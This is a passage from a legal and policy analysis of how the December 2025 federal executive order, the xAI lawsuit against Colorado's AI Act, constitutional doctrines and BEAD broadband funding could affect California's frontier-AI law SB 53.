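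Under section 9, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the federal government. A company that wanted SB 53 on the Commerce list could not use the order to sue the department for missing its deadline.

### The child-safety exception

Section 8(b) is the only part of the order that protects any state laws. It bars the two advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure, or on a state government's purchase and use of AI. The list also includes "other topics as shall be determined."

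The exception applies only to the recommendation to Congress. Sections 3 to 7 contain no similar exception, so, as Bullock points out, the Task Force could still sue over a child-safety law, and agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

Politics probably explains the child-safety exception. Child safety matters to voters in both parties, and Republicans who wanted to override state AI laws had usually made some concession to it. The final version of the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025, for example, tried to exempt laws on "child online safety." The leaked draft of the December order had no such concession, which surprised Bullock. He reads the exception mainly as a sign of what the administration prefers, and reports that some right-leaning commentators expected agencies to spare child-safety laws without being told to. The White House has since promised more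 broadly not to target state laws that seek to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Bullock doubts that the government could keep to a policy of leaving child-safety laws alone. The category is vague, and a state could rewrite a law that the White House dislikes so that it focuses on children.

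None of this helps SB 53 much. The act concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and it has no provisions specifically about children. California could describe it as consumer protection, but that would be a very broad reading of the White House's promise. CalCompute might qualify under the exception for computing infrastructure, but it imposes no duties on companies, so the administration has little reason to preempt it anyway. The advisers could have used the open-ended category to exempt laws on catastrophic risk, but the order did not require them to.

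### What changed after the draft leaked

The draft that leaked in November 2025 was much more hostile to SB 53. In the draft's statement of purpose, the White House criticized Colorado's and California's laws by name. It dismissed the premise of SB 53 as a "purely speculative suspicion that AI might 'pose significant catastrophic risk.'" It also suggested that such laws were the work of "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy." Regulatory capture occurs when established companies use regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by burdening smaller competitors.

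The signed order keeps the draft's criticism of Colorado but drops its references to SB 53, catastrophic risk and regulatory capture. The two versions are otherwise almost the same in substance, including their instructions to agencies.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the deletion lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable." He called it a minor win for people who worry about serious risks from future AI systems. In his view, SB 53 would be an awkward example of an onerous law. It is by most accounts light-touch, because it asks developers for the kind of safety protocols they already write and publish. He also noted that the White House had taken catastrophic risks quite seriously in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the draft's language would have reversed the administration's position.

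Given this last point, the White House may have made the deletion to avoid contradicting its own plan, not because it had changed its mind about California. The operative sections support Bullock's caution, because the White House kept the disclosure category in section 4 and the FCC proceeding in section 6, both of which suit SB 53 far better than Colorado's law.

Bullock noticed one change that could hurt the states. The draft told agencies to review their discretionary grants, and the signed order also tells them to consult Sacks during the review. Bullock thought Sacks might be too busy to examine every agency's response, but that Sacks's involvement could make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money.

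On February 19, 2026, two of the administration's Republican allies in the House, Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to list Colorado's law, New York City's ordinance on AI hiring tools, and New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that resembles SB 53 (Evans 2026). They did not mention SB 53, but the omission means little because they were writing about their home states and said that their list was not comprehensive. They objected to the RAISE Act's incident reporting and argued that the law would make New York "another de facto national regulator." Anyone who accepts that argument would probably apply it to California too, which has its own incident reporting and is home to most of the companies concerned.

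### The case for the order, and California's reply

Trump had argued against a patchwork of state AI laws before he signed the order, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." In its fact sheet on the order, the White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*, and warned that differing rules on compliance, disclosure and reporting could raise costs and slow innovation.

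The number of bills exaggerates the burden, because most never become law. Evans and Langworthy, who support the order, cite 145 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before. That is still a lot, and the growth gives the administration a reasonable point about the trend. But few of those laws concern frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison of state frontier AI laws covered three, and the Illinois and New York laws had both borrowed from California's.

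The administration's other main reason is competition with China. ABC News reports that Trump called it too risky to let states clutter the rules for an industry spending trillions of dollars. Evans and Langworthy warn of losing economic growth and AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party. They cite an estimate that Colorado's law could reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its GDP by more than $4 billion by 2030.

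Even if that estimate is right, it does not apply to SB 53. Colorado's law, as first enacted, covered businesses of all sizes that used AI for important decisions about people, while SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very large developers. To show that SB 53 weakens the United States against China, the administration would need evidence that the act has slowed one of those developers. In 2026 the act did not require any of them to delay a model, and OpenAI asked California to make it stricter.

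Critics of the order included members of both parties, civil liberties groups and consumer groups. They worried that a ban on state rules would benefit large AI companies that already face little oversight. Bullock also cautions that the phrase "national policy framework" in the order's title suggests new federal rules, though only sections 6 and 8 could lead to any. He considers the order's main purpose to be removing state laws. If it did so and Congress and the FCC did nothing, the largest developers would again publish safety plans only when they chose to.

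California had the most to lose from the order. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the state has enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016 and that the order worried state officials. Scott Wiener accused Trump of rewarding his donors. Before the order, he had made the more substantial argument that the federal government would not pass meaningful rules of its own, and so far he has been right. Newsom did not back down after the order, and his administration's recommendations of November 2026 go well beyond SB 53.

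The order did little to deter other states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. White House officials seem to have had more influence by calling legislators in Republican-led states to get bills changed. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes this approach as "whack-a-mole." Such calls are unlikely to work on the Democrats who run California.

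### Missed deadlines and the unpublished Commerce list

The Justice Department met its deadline with a day to spare. Three other tasks were due on March 11, 2026, and the agencies missed the deadline for all three.

| Section | Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department sets up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Done on January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce publishes its list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June 22; no reliable report of it since |
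| 5(a) | Commerce issues a notice on AI laws and broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Guidance on non-deployment funds still missing on September 30 |
| 5(b) | All agencies review their discretionary grants | None | No sign by mid-June that any state had lost money |
| 6 | FCC opens a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline depends on the list |
| 7 | FTC issues a policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed version on July 1 |
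| 8 | White House advisers recommend a federal law | None | Published on March 20 |

Axios reported on April 24 that Commerce and the FTC had neither completed nor announced the three overdue tasks. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, and an FTC spokesman said its statement would come out "very soon." Commerce did not answer questions. Axios noted that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that could survive in court, which probably explains part of the delay.

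On June 22, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had yet to publish its evaluation, which left the FCC waiting. A week earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the White House gave no indication that it had withheld money or gone to court over a state's AI law. The part about going to court was out of date, because the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April.

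The FTC finally acted on July 1, when it asked for comments by July 31 on a proposed statement. Its announcement cites Colorado's law as the example of a state forcing companies to alter their models' output, although Colorado had replaced that law in May. The announcement does not mention SB 53.

AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says that Commerce published the list on March 11, 2026 and named SB 53 as onerous. This is almost certainly false, because Axios was still reporting the list as overdue six weeks after that date, and Jung more than three months after it. The same site's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* says that the FTC issued its policy statement on March 11, but the FTC's own announcement shows that it only proposed one in July. Both entries may be reporting the order's deadlines as if they were events.

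Jung's commentary is the latest explicit confirmation that the list had not been published. No established news outlet is known to have reported its publication since, and an official finding against California's best-known AI law would have attracted wide coverage. The list was therefore probably still unpublished in early December 2026, almost nine months after it was due.

Commerce's handling of the broadband money suggests the same. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, published a notice on September 3 about some of the roughly $21 billion left in the program. The notice covers only a new round of network building and leaves other (non-deployment) uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day, the agency said that more guidance on non-deployment funds would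 not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Six senators from both parties were still asking for it on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Trump wanted to deny these funds to states on the Commerce list. As long as NTIA had no rules for spending them, Commerce was under less pressure to decide which states to exclude.

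Jung believes that the administration shifted its strategy in the spring to focus on Congress, the only branch that can preempt state laws broadly. That would explain why the White House showed so little concern that the list had not been published. The list may also have become harder to write. Colorado's law was the obvious first entry until the state replaced it, and the remaining frontier AI laws are harder to present as onerous when one of the largest developers wants California's strengthened.

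Because of the delay, Bullock's estimate of "merely probable" for SB 53 is still untested. There is no known published federal finding that the act is onerous, and without a list, section 5(a) gives Commerce no basis for denying California broadband money over it. The instruction still stands despite the missed deadline, so Commerce could publish the list at any time, which would start the FCC's 90 days. The Task Force can sue without the list.

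## The Colorado lawsuit and whether SB 53 would survive in court

Colorado's AI law is the only state AI law the Justice Department is known to have challenged in court in 2026, and it did so by joining a suit xAI had already filed. No judge decided whether the law was constitutional, because Colorado agreed to pause enforcement 15 days after xAI sued and then replaced the law. The case still matters for SB 53 because two of xAI's six arguments would apply to it in much the same way. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53.

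### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as hiring or mortgage approvals. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination," which included unlawful differences in outcome between groups as well as deliberate bias. They also had to document how they tested for bias, publish a summary, and alert the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 while expressing "reservations," and the legislature later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026.

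xAI sued on April 9, 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company asks a federal court in Denver to declare the act unconstitutional and to stop Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing it against xAI. Its central argument is that designing an AI model is a form of speech. xAI says it built its chatbot, Grok, to seek the truth without regard to politics. Every way of meeting Colorado's duty of care, it argues, would mean changing Grok's training data, design or fine-tuning, and therefore its message.

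The company also challenges an exemption in the act. Using AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as algorithmic discrimination. xAI argues that Colorado was punishing one kind of discrimination and approving another, violating both the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause.

The exemption was a weakness in the act, but the claim that the act would have forced Grok to distort the truth is harder to accept. Bullock, who thinks the act was a bad law, points out that it prohibited only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so it could have required a false answer only if another valid law already did.

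### The Justice Department joins, and Colorado agrees to wait

On April 24 the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. It made only the equal protection argument. The Justice Department (2026) said that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences by race and sex, yet excused discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, accused such laws of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

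Arguing equal protection had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government join on that ground the same day.

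Also on April 24, Colorado agreed to hold off enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. xAI is to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a law while a case continues. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The pause also covers any replacement that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session, and its wording does not limit it to xAI. The magistrate judge gave practical reasons, such as sparing both sides the cost of litigation, and did not address the Constitution.

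In his WLF commentary, Andy Jung counts this as the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement." Enforcement did stop, but with Colorado's consent, and the state's leaders were reluctant defenders of the act. Weiser had called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Polis had released draft language for a replacement in March, before xAI sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Bonta, who is suing OpenAI and wants stricter rules than SB 53, would be a much less reluctant defender.

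### The replacement law

Colorado's legislators introduced a new bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, both houses had passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the yearly impact assessments. But ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that it keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado therefore dropped the duty at the center of the Justice Department's complaint, and the duties that remain are the kind that make up most of SB 53.

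The lawsuit is still open. xAI must request its injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law. Those rules were still in draft on October 26, when the state held a public hearing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final version would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If Colorado adopted the rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17, so the law could take effect before the court received the request, although Weiser could not yet enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that the case could delay the effective date.

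If xAI challenges the new disclosure duties, a ruling on them would be more informative for California than a ruling on the old act could have been. It would not bind federal courts in California, which are in a different appellate circuit.

### Which arguments would carry over

| xAI's claim against Colorado | Would it work against SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The act changes what the model says (First Amendment) | Hardly, because SB 53 does not regulate models' answers |
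| The act forces companies to make disclosures (First Amendment) | Yes, with little change |
| The act regulates conduct outside the state (commerce clause and other provisions) | Weakly, because the leading developers are in California |
| The act burdens interstate trade too heavily (commerce clause) | Yes, though the burden is smaller |
| The act is too vague (due process) | In part |
| The act favors some groups over others (equal protection) | No, because SB 53 does not sort people into groups |

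The Justice Department made only the equal protection claim, which is useless against SB 53, so the task force would need new arguments to challenge that law. The December order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The order also allows the task force to use any other legal ground.

Vagueness is the least promising of the claims against Colorado's law that could also be made against SB 53. A law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and xAI complained that Colorado had left terms such as "reasonable care" undefined. SB 53 also leaves unclear exactly when deception by a model has "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and how to count violations. But companies write the frameworks they must follow, so they create much of any vagueness in the act's main duty. A company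 facing a large penalty for one ambiguous incident might persuade a judge that the act had not given it fair warning. That ruling would block the penalty but probably leave the rest of the act in force.

### Interstate trade: *Pike* and *Ross*

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade, even when Congress has not acted. Judges almost always strike down laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 does not do this, since it applies to any developer above its thresholds, and most of the companies it affects are Californian. A challenger would therefore have to argue that SB 53, though even-handed, burdens interstate trade too much.

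That argument comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The company already packed them at a plant about 30 miles away in California, and a new plant would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company because Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation did not justify the cost of an unnecessary plant. The Court said that a law that treats everyone alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits."

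*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very tight confinement. California gets nearly all of its pork from elsewhere, so the ban mostly affected farmers in other states, and the industry alleged that it would raise their production costs by about 9 percent. The Court unanimously refused to hold that a state law is invalid, or almost always invalid, because it has large effects outside the state. It also rejected the producers' claim under *Pike*, by five votes to four.

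The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against state AI laws in September 2025. As Bullock summarizes it, the firm argues that laws such as New York's RAISE Act "are unlikely" to deliver the large safety benefits promised to state residents, while burdening developers across the country. On this view, the burden is clearly excessive because there are almost no benefits to weigh against it. xAI similarly called the benefits of Colorado's act speculative, and added that AI, like railways and the internet, needs one national set of rules.

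Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed. He argues that whether a safety law will work is a policy judgment, and the *Ross* majority said that such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. The *Pike* court also distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws, an area where it had long accepted local regulation.

He may be too confident about *Ross*, however. He reads the main opinion as saying that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately discriminate against outsiders, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why the pork producers should lose. Three thought judges had no sensible way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, and four thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade. (Two accepted both reasons.) The four dissenters would have let the case continue, and two members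 of the majority also wanted to keep *Pike* balancing. Six of the nine justices therefore accepted that a law could fail the test without discriminating against anyone, which gives the administration a possible argument against SB 53.

The test in xAI's complaint would be awkward to apply to SB 53. It has four parts: the nature of the local benefits, the size of the burden, whether the burden is clearly excessive, and whether the state could achieve the same benefits with less effect on trade.

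The burden is the easiest issue for California. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take about 1 percent of revenue from a company just above $500 million, the smallest that bears the act's main duties. The pork producers lost even though they alleged a 9 percent rise in costs, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a share of revenue and the other a change in costs. No company is known to have delayed a model because of SB 53, whereas xAI told the Denver court that it might have to retrain Grok to comply with Colorado's law.

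A challenger would do better to focus on the law's benefits. The best-known AI incident of 2026 fell outside the act's reporting rules, according to the state's own officials, and many of the year's leading models may have fallen below its computing threshold. If SB 53 achieves nothing, even a small burden might look excessive. California could reply that *Pike* concerns "putative" benefits, meaning those a law is supposed to bring. A rule meant to give early warning of mass deaths easily qualifies, and gaps in a first version are no reason for a judge to strike it down, since the legislature could fix them much more easily than the courts could replace the law.

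xAI argued that, as an alternative to its law, Colorado could test AI models for bias and publish the results. That approach would not work for much of SB 53, because California cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and no outside test would reveal how well the company guards its weights.

SB 53's effects outside California create a separate problem. Its definition of a frontier developer doesn't require any connection with the state, so read literally, it could apply to a laboratory in Texas with no office, employee or customer in California. In a footnote to *Ross*, the Court left open the possibility of striking down laws that directly regulate outside transactions by people with no connection to the state. xAI relied on that footnote in Colorado. To show that Colorado was regulating beyond its borders, the company pointed out that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all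 have their headquarters in California. That fact helps California defend SB 53, because it would be regulating companies that train, manage or sell their models from within the state. California courts also presume that state laws do not apply elsewhere unless the legislature says so, which would probably exempt the Texas laboratory without the court having to strike down the act.

The location of these companies also weakens the usual reason for judges to step in, which is that a state may burden outsiders who have little say in its politics. The companies affected by SB 53 had considerable influence over the bill, as the September 2025 amendments show. California would probably defeat a commerce clause challenge.

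### Required disclosures and free speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Judges examine some required disclosures more strictly than others, depending on the kind of speech, and how they classify SB 53's disclosures might decide the case.

Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to rules on commercial speech, requires an important purpose and a reasonably close fit between that purpose and the law. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that. Under this test,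 a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

A challenger would point instead to *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which binds federal trial courts in California. The state had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content, and X Corp., another of Musk's companies, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech because they made companies take positions on disputed political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

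xAI built on this ruling in its attack on Colorado's disclosures. It argues that *Zauderer* covers only commercial speech and only the correction of misleading advertisements. In its view, a report on how a company tests for bias advertises nothing, and scholars disagree so deeply about bias that no statement on it could be uncontroversial. The second step of the argument goes too far. xAI's own list of acceptable disclosures includes calorie counts and labels showing where meat comes from, and courts upheld those without treating them as cures for deceptive advertising.

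SB 53 requires several kinds of speech, and they are not equally exposed:

- **Basic facts at release.** A model's release date, languages and intended uses are plain facts about a particular product. *Zauderer* should protect this duty.
- **Confidential reports to OES.** An incident report resembles the accident reports that governments require from many industries. The summaries of risk from internal use involve more judgment, but the company is informing a regulator rather than addressing the public.
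- **Summaries of risk assessments.** These concern a particular product, and companies publish them when they launch it. But they contain predictions about disasters that have never happened.
- **The frontier AI framework.** This document is the most exposed. It describes a company's general policies, much like the reports in *X Corp.*, and the company must publish it whether or not it has anything to sell.

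Opponents would add that catastrophic risk is controversial. The leaked draft of the December order dismissed it as speculation, and AI researchers still disagree about how likely it is. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, largely because most regulators did not share the state's view of the danger. California may likewise be unable to make a company discuss a danger that the company considers imaginary.

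But California wrote the glyphosate warning, whereas SB 53 has each developer write its own framework. A company can say that its models pose almost no catastrophic risk if it honestly believes this. It must explain what it tests and who decides whether to release a model, but those are facts about its conduct, even if its reasons are disputable. SB 53's subjects are also far less political than those in *X Corp.* People argue about what counts as hate speech, but nobody seriously defends helping someone build a nerve agent. The Supreme Court also said in 2018 that it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

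If a court applied strict scrutiny to the framework anyway, the duty to publish it would be hard to defend. California's purpose, preventing mass deaths, is about as compelling as a purpose can be, but the law fits that purpose poorly. A judge would ask why a law about catastrophic risk does not cover a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, or why it exempts a developer with $400 million in revenue from the framework duty. xAI has also disputed the need for mandatory disclosure. It told the Denver court that many laboratories already publish reports on bias, and that a state has no compelling reason to fill a "modest gap" in what the public can already read.

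This last argument is difficult for California's lawyers. Their best evidence against a commerce clause claim is that the large companies were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so the act places little burden on them. Under strict scrutiny, the same evidence suggests that the state did not need to compel publication. The lawyers would answer that companies can stop voluntary publication at any time, and that several have already weakened their promises.

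If a court struck down the duty to publish the framework, it could use the severability clause to keep the rest of the act, perhaps including the duty to write a framework and follow it. Companies would have a weak First Amendment argument against that duty because it governs what they do. But if frameworks were secret, groups such as the Midas Project could no longer compare a company's promises with its conduct, and the attorney general would depend even more on whistleblowers.

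### The test case over training data

The closest existing test of how SB 53 might fare in court involves another California law, AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

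xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that the state was compelling it to speak and was taking its trade secrets without compensation. The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* recounts. In July 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that the law served "an important governmental interest" in openness to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The phrase belongs to intermediate scrutiny, so the state was evidently prepared to defend the law under a stricter test than *Zauderer*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

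xAI could still win, because the denial of a preliminary injunction is not a final judgment. But a California federal court has now considered a required AI disclosure after *X Corp.* and left it in force. SB 53 is in some ways easier to defend than AB 2013. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under SB 53, which removes much of the basis for a takings claim, and preventing a disaster is a more important purpose than informing customers about training data. But SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they judge catastrophic risk, which is harder to defend because it is less purely factual than a list of data sources.

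If the Ninth Circuit decides that AB 2013 requires ordinary commercial disclosures, SB 53's transparency reports will be fairly safe from legal challenge, and its frameworks will be safer than they are now. If the court extends *X Corp.* to AI developers' technical disclosures, a challenge to the frameworks becomes much more attractive. Either ruling would probably matter more to SB 53 than the outcome of the Colorado lawsuit.

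### No existing federal rule to preempt it

The December order also suggests that existing federal regulations could preempt state AI laws. For SB 53, that would require a regulation that conflicts with it or fills the same field, and none appears to exist. The closest was the Biden Commerce Department's attempt to make frontier developers report to it under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness. That attempt relied on an executive order that Trump has since revoked, and it would have added federal duties to California's without necessarily overriding them.

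Bullock also argues that if a federal rule plausibly preempted a costly state AI law, the companies bearing the cost could sue without waiting for the Justice Department. In December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws, and he concluded that the task force would have little basis for preemption claims until new federal rules appeared. The FCC and FTC proceedings in the December order are attempts to create such rules. The FTC's July 2026 proposal concerns ideology (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), so it does not help in challenging a law on safety disclosures.

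With no regulation to cite, the administration might turn to foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors, but the Court held that it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries about survivors' claims. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 similarly interferes with the president's handling of an AI race with China. *Garamendi* is the most interesting precedent for the federal side because it involved a California disclosure law and no conflicting federal statute. But the president in that case had actual agreements with foreign governments. A policy of "global AI dominance" is much less specific, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety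 plan would undermine it. In 2008 the Court also refused to let a president override Texas law to carry out an international court's judgment, because Congress had not authorized him to do so.

Preemption is therefore the weakest of the main theories today. It is also the easiest for Congress to strengthen, since a new federal law could create the conflict with state law that the theory now lacks.

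### Who could sue, and who would want to

Any company with duties under SB 53 could probably challenge it. A company does not have to break the law first, as xAI argued in Denver, but it must show that the law arguably covers what it does and that it has good reason to fear enforcement. A frontier developer could also wait and argue in its defense that SB 53 is unconstitutional if Bonta sued it for penalties.

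Trade associations can sue on behalf of their members. NetChoice, which opposed SB 1047, asked a federal court in October 2026 to block a California law requiring mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. To challenge SB 53, an association would need at least one member that the act covers. Startups that dislike the law in principle would not be enough, because most have no duties under it.

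The Justice Department could sue California directly, as it sued Arizona over its immigration law in the case that reached the Supreme Court in 2012. Jung notes in his WLF commentary that the department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would face greater challenges alone. The federal government would have a clear interest in enforcing its own regulations, if any applied, and it has a reasonable one in protecting interstate trade. Free speech is the strongest argument against SB 53 but the hardest for the department to make alone, because the rights at stake belong to the companies. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the department could not sue Philadelphia over police violations of residents' constitutional rights without a statute allowing it. The task force could try to join a company's suit against SB 53, but without an equal protection claim in the case, it would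 not have the automatic right to join that it used in Colorado.

A free speech challenge to SB 53 would need a willing company, and the large developers have good reasons to stay out. Anthropic endorsed the act, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, and compliance costs them little. A company that sued would have to explain to customers, and to Bonta, why it objected to describing its safety precautions. It would also struggle to get a preliminary injunction, which requires proof of serious harm that money cannot repair later. A developer that has published a safety framework for years could hardly argue that publishing one would cause it such harm. The main change SB 53 made was to penalize developers for breaking their frameworks, and the free speech argument against that penalty is weak because it regulates conduct.

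xAI is the likeliest exception. The Institute for Law & AI listed it in January 2026 as one of only two publicly known frontier developers, and Jenner & Block describes the Colorado suit as the latest in its efforts against state AI rules. xAI sued over AB 2013 just before January 1, 2026, when both that law and SB 53 took effect, but it is not known to have challenged SB 53. It may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit, since a win there would give it a much better case against the frameworks.

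The companies are also reluctant to sue partly because SB 53 is mild. If the legislature adopts the independent testing and baseline standards that Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026, compliance will cost more, and challengers will have a real burden to cite in a commerce clause case. Developers that accept having to publish their own plans may be more willing to sue over a rule that lets someone else judge their models.

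## Broadband money and federal agency rules as pressure on California

The administration can pressure California over SB 53 without suing, either by withholding federal money or by writing federal rules that might override the act. By early December 2026, neither approach had weakened SB 53. The FTC had published a proposal, and the other agencies involved had produced less.

### The money left over from BEAD

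Congress created BEAD in 2021, and in June 2023 the NTIA divided the program's $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories. They had to pay for networks first and could then spend the remaining money, called "non-deployment" funds, on related needs such as digital literacy classes or computers for people who could not afford one.

The surplus in the federal broadband program grew enormously after June 2025, when the NTIA rewrote the program's rules. The agency told states to look for the cheapest technology instead of favoring fiber-optic cable, and it withdrew its approval of all non-deployment spending. Bullock puts the eventual surplus at more than $21 billion, about half of the program. Arielle Roth, who heads the NTIA, credits the surplus to the administration's focus on low-cost options. According to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), Democrats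 say the rewrite was really meant to benefit Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service.

The December order would deny this money to states on the Commerce list, but Commerce is not known to have published the list or the policy notice that would apply the restriction to BEAD. On June 30 Roth told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice and that the result would "comply with the law." Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI."

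Roth also promised guidance on the leftover money "this summer," but the NTIA's September notice offered only the new round of network building, so every state is still waiting, whatever its AI laws. Some Republicans are among the impatient. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chairs the subcommittee, supports spending some of the money on modern 911 call systems, and Roll Call quotes Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska asking for farm technology. An AI condition that led to lawsuits could delay those projects too.

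### What California could lose

California's share of BEAD in 2023 was about $1.86 billion. On August 31, 2026 the administration awarded the state $1.42 billion of it for building networks. The most that could be left for other uses is therefore:

$1.86 billion − $1.42 billion = $0.44 billion

The real figure is probably lower, because administrative costs and the new building round may use up some of the remainder. Even $440 million is only about $11 per resident. California's budget for the 2025–26 fiscal year was about $321 billion, so the loss would be:

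$0.44 billion ÷ $321 billion ≈ 0.14 percent

California spends that much in half a day. It also has less at stake than most states, because about a quarter of its broadband allocation is left over, compared with about half nationally.

In mid-2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to put the same pressure on states through BEAD, the federal broadband program. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, wrote then that small conservative states with many rural residents need the money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass." Bullock thinks the funding threats are the part of the December order most likely to affect state AI legislation, mainly because Republican-led states need the money more and are less willing to fight Trump.

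California might also give up SB 53 and still not get the broadband money. The state has passed many AI laws, and any other one on the Commerce Department's list would make it ineligible.

### A condition that California accepted and disputes

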